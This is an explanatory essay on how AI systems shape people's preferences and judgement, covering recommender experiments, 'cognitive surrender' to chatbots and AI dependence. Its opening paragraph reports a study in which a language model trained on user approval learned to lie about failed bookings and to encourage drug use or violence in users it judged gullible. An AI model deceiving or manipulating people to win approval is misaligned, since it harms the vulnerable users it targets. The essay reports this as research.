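Training chatbots on users' approval creates a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors. When users wondered whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. When users treated it as a therapist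 and sought approval for drug use or violence, it encouraged them. It did this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model identified those users from cues in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and gave everyone else sensible advice.

The experiment is alarming, but it mostly doesn't show preferences changing. The false booking changed a belief, and leaving out drawbacks changed a choice. The therapy chatbot encouraged a wish the user already had. Other language models also played the users, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. However, real people have also given higher ratings to some answers that weaken their judgement.

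### By whose preferences?

A designer who knows all this and wants to serve the user well must still decide whether the user's earlier or later preferences count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, so the assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her later one.

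Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same step may get a different score depending on how the person has changed.

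Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his tastes at the time, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob wants the system never to do this before he is converted but always to do it afterwards, so no plan is best by both sets of tastes. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

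Most people will side with the original Bob, but a rule that protects him also has to work in other cases, including those where people are glad to have changed. For example, a listener who enjoys pop and finds jazz tedious might rate an evening of pop at 6 and an evening of jazz at 2. Suppose one evening of jazz changes her taste (in life it takes longer), so that she then rates pop at 5 and jazz at 9. A streaming service can play her either three evenings of pop or three evenings of jazz.

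| Standard | Three evenings of pop | Three evenings of jazz | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial taste | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Pop |
| Taste at the time | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | Jazz |
| Final taste | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | Jazz |
| Taste without the service's influence | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Pop |

If an AI system judges by a listener's initial taste, she never discovers jazz. Carroll and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a patient called Charlie wants at the outset, including his unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging them. Following people's initial preferences can also change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him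 into that life and keeps him there.

Judging by her final taste gives the result we want for jazz, but the same test would also justify converting Bob. Any influence passes if the person ends up pleased with it. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots comes close to this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have swayed them.

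The no-influence baseline is what she would have liked if the service had left her alone. The table is based on the assumption that she would have stuck with pop. If a friend was about to introduce her to jazz anyway, the baseline would favour jazz, and it is odd for the verdict to depend on that. The baseline also rules out any improvement that only the system could bring about, yet a good teacher is useful because the pupil wouldn't have made the same progress alone. Finding the baseline is difficult too, because the random recommendations used as a stand-in in the 2022 simulation also influence people.

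A reflective standard would use the taste she would endorse after thinking it over with full information. The table has no row for this standard because the ratings don't show which taste she would endorse. It probably gives sensible results for both jazz and Bob, but someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and she can't fully know what loving jazz is like until she loves it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. The pop lover rates the jazz plan at 6 and doing nothing at 18, so she vetoes the plan, just as the original Bob vetoes the conspiracy videos. The rule is safe, but in many cases it rules out everything the system could do.

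If we relabel pop as ordinary news and jazz as conspiracy videos, every number and verdict in the table stays the same, though hardly anyone would want the same verdict in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence looks welcome while the mathematics stays identical. So we can't tell a good change from a bad one by the ratings before and after.

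Whether it is acceptable to change what someone wants may depend on how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" from "illegitimate" changes in people's moral preferences. It suggests giving weight to judgements that people reached after considering all the information in front of them, and concludes that designers need to know what caused a change before they can respond to it properly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) asks whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. It warns that an assistant might faithfully pursue a person's stated goal while making her less and less able to reconsider it.

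These conditions separate the two cases. The listener could skip a track, read about the musicians and go back to pop whenever she liked. If the service had hidden the pop, or had told her that her friends all found it childish, her new love of jazz would look different even with the same ratings. It would look different again if she had asked the service to teach her to like jazz. Bob's videos probably fail the condition about understanding the consequences. Using these conditions seems the most promising approach, and it is close to what philosophers mean by authenticity. The practical drawback is that a company can't check any of them by counting clicks.

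### Adaptive preferences

Social theorists faced a version of this problem before recommenders existed. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his belief about the grapes, but Elster was interested in cases where the desire itself fades. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit what a person can get, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. This is different from deliberately trying to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

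Elster used the idea to criticize utilitarians, who judge a society by how far people get what they want. A society could do well on that measure by offering people so little that they stopped wishing for more. The same goes for a company that judges its video app by user satisfaction. If the app offers only short clips and its users lose interest in long films, they may end up very satisfied.

Adaptation can be sensible even when nobody decides on it, as when someone who can no longer climb mountains comes to prefer painting. Elster's rough test for telling adaptation from learning is to bring back the missing options. Someone who had merely adapted will want them again, while someone who learned from experience will not. The listener who keeps playing jazz when pop is available has learned something. But Bob wouldn't go back to ordinary news either, even though nobody took it away from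 him, so the test would count his preference as learned. It can detect preferences that come from a lack of options, but not those that come from a push.

Both processes can occur in a feed. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study adapt much as Elster described, drifting towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. Unlike the vine in the fable of the fox and the grapes, a company may well profit when its users come to want what it can supply cheaply.

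### Experiments on real audiences

Most experiments with real people measure political attitudes, which mix beliefs with preferences. They have found small effects or none.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage from recommendations that were either balanced or tilted three to one towards the side of the video they had just watched. The tilt changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for a video to persuade someone but far too short for anyone to develop new tastes.

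Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a longer test with Facebook around the 2020 American election, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. In a study of 23,377 people, they changed the feeds of consenting users for three months, reducing posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% of what people saw to 36%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed noticeably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained, so seeing fewer of them for three months hadn't reduced people's interest in them.

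In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

Ranking a social media feed may change some users' political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. For people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no measurable effect on their politics, as at Facebook. But for the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative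 direction. For instance, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

The ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, many of them run by conservative activists, and they kept seeing posts from those accounts after the ranking stopped. This may explain why switching the ranking off didn't undo the effect of switching it on. The list of followed accounts is the kind of lasting state that the two-period example assumes, though it is stored in the software rather than in anyone's mind. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since people who choose a chronological feed could be unusual in ways the survey didn't measure.

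The Facebook and X results are both compatible with a real effect of around a tenth of a standard deviation, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook study could rule out effects of 0.12 or more, and the X study found an effect of 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21.

Experiments of seven weeks to three months make it unlikely that an ordinary feed quickly remakes the politics of the average adult user. They can't detect a change that takes years or one that happened before the study began. If the shift on X continued at the same pace, it would reach almost 0.9 standard deviations after a year, and if it levelled off at once, it would remain at 0.12. The first seems very unlikely, but a seven-week experiment can't distinguish between the two. These studies also tested only the feeds that companies were running at the time. None compared a short-sighted recommender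 with one that plans for the long run, which is the kind the theory predicts will cause trouble.

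## Cognitive delegation: offloading a task, deferring to advice and giving up judgement

Unlike people influenced by a feed, people who consult a chatbot have asked it a question, and they can hand over anything from a calculation to the whole judgement. Psychologists and philosophers have separate names for several ways of delegating, which are easy to confuse because a person can reach the same answer by any of them.

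### One question and four ways of using a machine

Suppose the woman from the loan example wants to know whether she can afford to lend her brother $2,000.

She might list her income and bills, have a chatbot add them up, check whether the total looks right and then decide. This is cognitive offloading. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert use the term for physical actions that reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or tilting one's head to read a crooked sign.

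She might instead ask a budgeting program that has forecast her bank balance every month for two years, usually more accurately than she did. If it forecasts that she can afford the loan, she accepts this without redoing the sums, because she has good reason to think its forecasts are better than hers. This is reasoned deference, and people defer to doctors and accountants in the same way.

Or her banking app might show a green tick next to the $2,000 while a letter from her landlord about a rent increase, which the app has no access to, lies on the table. If she goes by the tick and forgets the increase, that is automation bias. It would also be automation bias if the app usually warned her about expensive plans and she took the lack of a warning to mean that this one was fine.

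She might also ask a chatbot whether she can afford it, read a confidently worded paragraph saying that she can, and tell her brother that she has thought it over and can manage. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender. The person adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny, and may even believe that she did the reasoning.

These terms overlap, and one careless evening with a banking app could be an example of both automation bias and surrender. But automation bias leads to mistakes by definition, whereas someone who surrenders to a good chatbot will often be right. Deference and surrender are harder to tell apart, since in both cases the woman takes the answer without checking it. They differ in why she takes it and what would have stopped her. If the budgeting program had assumed twice her real salary, she would have stopped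 relying on it if she was deferring, but wouldn't have noticed if she was surrendering.

Deference and surrender are both cognitive delegation, because in both she hands over the reasoning behind a judgement. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) use "delegation" more narrowly, for outsourcing that leaves people less able to do the task alone. She could be right to trust the program today and still be worse at budgeting in five years, so whether she loses that ability is a separate question.

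### AI as a third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, names that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the standard illustration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The intuitive System 1 answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People use System 2 to check that answer and work out the correct one, 5 cents.

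Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a System 3, which, unlike the first two systems, is outside the brain. It runs automatically, draws on large amounts of data and responds to the user. A person can then reach an answer by several routes. In offloading, she works on the problem, brings in the AI's output and weighs it. In surrender, she has at most a brief intuition before asking the AI, then accepts its answer without weighing it. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which she hands the question straight to the AI without thinking about it at all.

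The list of routes is useful, but it's doubtful that AI is a system in the same sense as Systems 1 and 2, which are ways in which one mind works. A chatbot is a source of answers, like a clever friend. Unlike an encyclopaedia, it can reason and reply, but so can a friend, and nobody has proposed counting friends as a separate system.

Shaw and Nave didn't compare the chatbot with a human adviser, so their experiments can't settle this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison. People who discussed reasoning questions with an adviser relied on an AI 83% of the time and on another participant 65% of the time. The gap is large, but it looks like a difference in how much people trust the two kinds of adviser. The human advisers also weren't experts.

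### Shaw and Nave's experiments

The participants attempted seven reworded puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Nobody had to use the chatbot or follow its answers.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about two-thirds of them with access to a chatbot. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles.

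| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong (14.3 from the figures in the table). People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without one. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

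The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under time pressure who opened the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more often.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and their accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. That was still about 19 percentage points below the 64.2% they scored on the puzzle they had to solve alone. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, it is impossible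 to tell which of them helped.

Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a short intelligence test, were more likely to resist them. Trust was the most consistent of the three predictors, since the other two didn't reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot in the second experiment. In that experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without one.

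Shaw told PsyPost that the work was "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a complete map of everyday AI use (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave also didn't test whether a chatbot's human-like manner contributes to cognitive surrender.

### What the figures of 73% and 80% count

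Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* repeats a figure of 73.2% from Ars Technica. Both figures are in Shaw and Nave's paper. The first experiment alone gave 79.8%, while 73.2% pools all the experiments, including participants who had a time limit and those who received money and feedback to keep them alert.

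Both include only puzzles on which someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Even so, the chatbot didn't mislead everyone who agreed with it. Its wrong answer was the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "accepted" the wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although people opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on people who didn't open it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27% of the cases where people consulted it (14.3 / 52.8). That is still a big effect, but it is about a third of the number in the headlines.

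Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from a person's final answer. They classify anyone who followed the chatbot's wrong answer as having surrendered, and anyone who overrode it and got the puzzle right as having offloaded. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the flaw would count as having surrendered.

Questions about small visual details in films avoid the problem of the tempting answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people such questions, including the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and the AI they could consult was nearly always wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28%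 to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People hardly ever declined even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it.

These people misjudged how much the AI knew. It would be unfair to call them lazy, because thinking harder doesn't help someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform. Without the AI, many had recognised that they didn't know the answer, but they no longer did once they had its advice. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones helped a little. In one experiment, it raised correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. Among people who had the same stakes and no AI, the rate of "I don't know" answers was 41%.

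### Correcting an AI's errors

Many jobs now consist of checking what an AI has produced. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people each check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors.

Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The others also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This small extra task led them to make fewer corrections and miss more errors, as one would expect if people want to save effort. But they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between participants, Beck and colleagues found no effect on accuracy.

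A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, though participants weren't told how they had done on them. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a favourable view missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures.

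Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. So they probably missed many errors because they didn't know the rules well enough, rather than because of automation bias. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI.

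### When deferring pays

Let q be the share of questions that a chatbot answers correctly. Suppose that access to it always raises a person's accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The average change in points is then

25q − 15(1 − q) = 40q − 15

This is positive whenever q is above 15/40, or 37.5% (about 36% with the unrounded figures). A chatbot that is right half the time adds 5 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time adds 21. A chatbot can help even if it is wrong more often than it is right, because people solved fewer than half of these puzzles alone, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil.

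The break-even point rises with people's own ability. In the third experiment, participants who received money and feedback got 64.2% right alone, 81.0% when the chatbot was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. They gained 16.8 percentage points or lost 18.7, so the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time (18.7 / 35.5) for them to break even. This figure is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone.

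Deferring to an ordinary chatbot is clearly a good strategy on puzzles like these, since the researchers had to instruct theirs to give wrong answers. Checking the chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily improve accuracy much. Di Santi and Florida suggest comparing a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. In the first experiment, the chatbot was right about 50% of the time, people alone 46%, and people with the chatbot about 51%, so people with the chatbot would have done almost as well by copying all its answers.

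Someone who completely surrenders judgement to a chatbot is right exactly as often as the chatbot. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One user accepts every answer and gets 900 right. Another checks the answers, catching 40% of the errors but wrongly rejecting 5% of the correct answers.

| Chatbot's correct answers | User who accepts everything | User who checks |
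|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 900 | 855 + 40 = 895 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 600 | 570 + 160 = 730 |

With the good chatbot, surrender gives five more correct answers than checking and takes far less time. But the user accepts all 100 errors, whereas a user who checks would have caught 40 of them. If one of those 40 was a dangerous dose of a medicine, the five extra correct answers don't make up for it. The second row shows what happens if an update makes the chatbot worse, or if the user starts asking about subjects on which it is less reliable. Checking then gives 130 more correct answers than surrender, instead of five fewer. A user who accepts everything also has no way to notice the change.

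Philosophers have argued about the same trade-off with human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses preemptionism, the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable authority instead of adding the verdict to those reasons. The argument for this view rests on the authority's track record. Suppose the budgeting program is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the woman about 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, with the program right on 27% and the woman on 7%. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in about four out of five of those cases.

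Lange still rejects preemptionism. An authority can overlook something that the user knows. Many AI systems give no reasons, so a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with such a system's diagnosis can't explain her conclusion. AI systems also show none of the hesitation that might warn her that a human colleague could be wrong. Lange thinks people should treat an AI's output as strong evidence to weigh alongside their own. They should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back if the question lies outside the area in which it has proved itself, if it shows bias or repeats its errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence it probably didn't consider.

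The landlord's letter is evidence of this last kind. The program is right in four out of five disagreements on average, but that average is a poor guide to a case in which she knows her future rent and the program doesn't. In ordinary cases she would do the same thing under Lange's rule as under preemptionism. The advantage of Lange's rule is that she has to keep paying attention to follow it, which also separates deference from surrender.

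Both views assume that she knows how reliable the system is, but people are bad at judging this from conversation. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful AI 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. People started out trusting the AI and stopped only when they learned that it had been wrong. The budgeting program gives the woman this feedback every month, when she can compare its forecast with her balance, but much of the advice people get from chatbots is never checked against what happens.

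### Questions without an answer key

The break-even calculation requires a value for q, and we can calculate q only where someone can check the answers. With records of enough loans, we could measure how well a chatbot predicts repayment, but nobody can check the woman's answer on how much her brother's trouble should count against her savings. Some philosophers believe that such questions have correct answers, but they have no agreed list of those answers from which to calculate a chatbot's track record. So for these questions, we can't use the argument for deferring to the more reliable judge.

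Suppose, though, that the chatbot could predict exactly what she would decide after a week of careful thought. She would save a week but still lack her own reasons for the decision. If her brother asks why she thinks he won't pay her back, she can reasonably reply that a good forecasting program gave a 20% chance of repayment. But he might also ask why he matters less to her than a new kitchen, and it would be strange to reply that a chatbot had worked it out.

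Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide how much to delegate when the choice depends on values. Shaw and Nave's results don't resolve this either, because they tested only puzzles with a single right answer, and they list moral judgement among the subjects for future research. People might be less willing to give up their judgement on values than on arithmetic, or more willing because no result will ever prove them wrong.

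### The extended mind

All of this assumes that the chatbot is outside the woman's mind. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of their users' minds. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga remembers the address, and we would say that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. The notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up. More generally, they argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it.

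If the argument covers chatbots, "surrender" is the wrong word. Inga doesn't give up her judgement when she trusts her memory, and the woman wouldn't give up hers by trusting a chatbot that was part of her own mind.

Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to every tool, however. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can get at it easily and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

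A chatbot on a phone does fairly well on availability but is less dependable than a notebook. The AI tool in Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment failed to respond to about 10% of requests, and a chatbot's provider can replace its model overnight.

Someone who surrenders her judgement to a chatbot easily meets the extended mind theory's condition of trust, because she endorses the chatbot's answers automatically, whether they are right or wrong. The condition concerns only how much a person trusts a tool, not whether the tool deserves it. Otto at least has a good reason to trust his notebook, because he wrote the entries himself.

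Most chatbot answers fail the condition of past endorsement. If the woman once typed her bills into the chatbot's memory, that list is much like Otto's notebook. But she had never considered whether she could afford to lend $2,000 until the chatbot told her she could. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the condition was necessary, since people seem to have some beliefs they never consciously endorsed. Without it, though, the theory counts far too much as belief. The woman would already believe everything the chatbot would tell her if she asked, including the populations of towns she has never heard of.

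A defender could reply that the chatbot extends her reasoning rather than her stock of beliefs, as pen and paper extend a person's ability to multiply. This describes offloading well, since she works with the output and judges it, but it fits surrender badly, because she then does hardly any reasoning for the chatbot to extend.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not make dependence on a chatbot safe. Clark and Chalmers themselves observed that if a tool is part of someone's mind, interfering with it can be as serious as interfering with the person. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would then be tampering with the woman's thinking, whereas on the ordinary view it would only be giving her bad advice.

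## Dependence and generalised delegation

The simplest way to find out whether someone depends on a system is to take it away. Suppose the woman from the loan example can't use any AI for two weeks. She has some degree of cognitive dependence if she can't work out what she can afford to lend her brother or write him a difficult letter, or if she doesn't feel able to.

How much skill someone has lost by relying on a tool depends partly on when we test her without it. Most people are clumsy on the first day without a familiar tool, and a skill that returns within a week is a smaller loss than one that takes years to relearn. The loss also depends on what she could do before. If she never learned to keep accounts, a budgeting program gave her a new ability without removing an old one. But a student who has used a chatbot for every essay since she was 14 may be unable to write one alone because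 she never learned how, even though she has lost no skill.

### Three kinds of dependence

Functional dependence is a lack of ability. Without the chatbot, the woman adds up her bills incorrectly or can't start writing. Psychological dependence is a lack of confidence, or distress when the system is unavailable. She writes a good letter but won't send it until the chatbot is back to check it. Structural dependence occurs when other people leave her no alternative. Her bank may have closed its branches and accept requests only through an AI assistant, or her employer may expect more reports a day than anyone could write unaided. Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations and governments have reasons to adopt AI quickly, which leaves little time to evaluate its effects on the people who have to use it.

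Practice helps with functional dependence, and one letter that turns out well may make her much more confident, but neither changes what the bank accepts. One kind of dependence can also lead to another. If her employer's quota leaves her no time to write anything herself, she will probably get worse at writing, and after a few poor attempts she may stop trusting herself.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

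Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of them, 74 people, agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect AI dependence. For example, their median response to a statement that they couldn't bear to lose access was the strongest disagreement on the scale, the same as the other respondents'.

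Much of the research behind such questionnaires borrows from the study of addiction, so they ask about craving and distress. The participants instead described turning to a chatbot constantly, saving effort, and handing over their learning, their decisions or the management of their feelings. Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length didn't differentiate the two groups. Some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, but someone who asks a quick question before every small decision would never see that warning.

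All three kinds of dependence appear in the answers. One programmer had noticed their coding skills weakening as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. They also felt pressure to work faster, which made hours of work without AI hard to justify. Another participant wrote "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", though they knew they could learn new things without one. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship.

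Nobody tested these people's skills, so the programmer may have become worse at coding or may only feel slow compared with the AI. Some of the most worrying accounts are secondhand, such as one about an acquaintance who had a chatbot set the children's bedtimes. Milton and colleagues recruited through a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns, so we can't use the figure of a quarter to estimate how common the feeling is among young Americans.

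OpenAI's own figure is far lower. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. A student who has a chatbot do all his maths homework may feel nothing for it, and someone who is deeply attached to a chatbot may keep excellent accounts without it. (Other researchers have looked for signs of dependence in the text of conversations.)

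"AI dependency" is not a recognised diagnosis. Some researchers have adapted the criteria for drug addiction to chatbots, but Milton and colleagues caution that this risks treating ordinary heavy use as an illness. A person can struggle badly when AI is taken away without being ill, just as most people would struggle if their job required long division without a calculator.

### When delegating becomes the default

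Generalised delegation is a change in a person's default way of making decisions. At first she decides for herself unless she has a reason to ask an AI, but later she lets the AI decide unless she has a reason to step in. She does this for meals, work and letters to her family, and no longer asks herself whether a decision is one she should make.

"Generalised delegation" has no settled definition, and researchers describe similar behaviour in other words. Milton and colleagues write of "acontextual use", meaning using chatbots in all sorts of situations whether or not they suit. This describes how widely a person uses chatbots, which isn't quite the same as generalised delegation. Someone might consult a chatbot about everything from skin care to a job offer, but consider each time whether to ask and what to do with the answer. She is a heavy user who still decides what to delegate.

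The change works like automatic enrolment in a pension plan, since people tend to stay with whatever requires nothing of them.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), which mostly defends such assistants, the philosopher John Danaher argues that someone who follows a recommendation she doesn't understand may still have a reason she does understand for relying on the system, such as its good record. He sees a serious problem only if her reliance becomes completely automatic, because then she no longer has even that reason in mind.

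Danaher raises a difficulty for this view. People do many things automatically without any machine. An experienced driver doesn't think about the pedals, and many people answer "I love you" by reflex. If it is bad to bypass conscious thought, these habits should be bad too. He considers three replies. We could accept that a thoughtless habit is just as bad wherever attention matters. We could say that people control their own habits better than they control a company's software, though he points out that culture also instils habits, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Or we could give habits the benefit of the doubt because they have deeper biological and cultural roots, but this presumes that habits are better without arguing for it.

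The withdrawal test suggests a better answer. The driver built her habit through practice, so she can take conscious control when a child runs into the road. Someone who has let an assistant handle every hard conversation for years may lack the skills to handle one alone.

### A loss that doesn't show

Dependence can grow even when each act of delegation is sensible. In an example with invented numbers, a woman who judges insurance claims gets 80% of them right, and an AI system gets 85% right. She accepts all of the system's answers, and without practice her own accuracy falls by two percentage points a month.

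| Months of delegation | Her accuracy without the system | Gap between her and the system | Her results with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 points | 85% |
| 2 | 76% | 9 points | 85% |
| 4 | 72% | 13 points | 85% |
| 6 | 68% | 17 points | 85% |

At the start she has a modest reason to delegate, a gain of five points. Delegating makes her worse, which gives her a stronger reason to delegate the next month. Neither she nor her manager can see this happening, because her results stay at 85%.

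The loss becomes visible when the system fails. An outage on the first day would have cut her accuracy to 80%, but after six months one would cut it to 68%. The loss can also show when the system becomes less accurate, for example if an update lowers its accuracy to 75%. At the start, she could have gained five points by switching back to her own judgement. After six months, that switch would lose her seven points, so she does better to keep using the system even though it is less accurate than she used to be.

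Real skills don't fade in a straight line. If they did, she would be getting every claim wrong after 40 months. Some skills may hardly fade at all. Experiments would have to show how fast they fade, but the loop requires only that the user loses some skill and that the system is already a little better than the user.

### The case for delegating

Danaher doesn't think that losing a skill is a good enough objection to delegating thought to AI. People have always handed mental work to others. His accountant does his tax returns, and an assistant books his travel. He cites the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. Whitehead compared "operations of thought" to "cavalry charges in a battle", since people can make only a few and should save them for decisive moments. If an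 AI assistant takes over trivial matters, its user can think about important ones.

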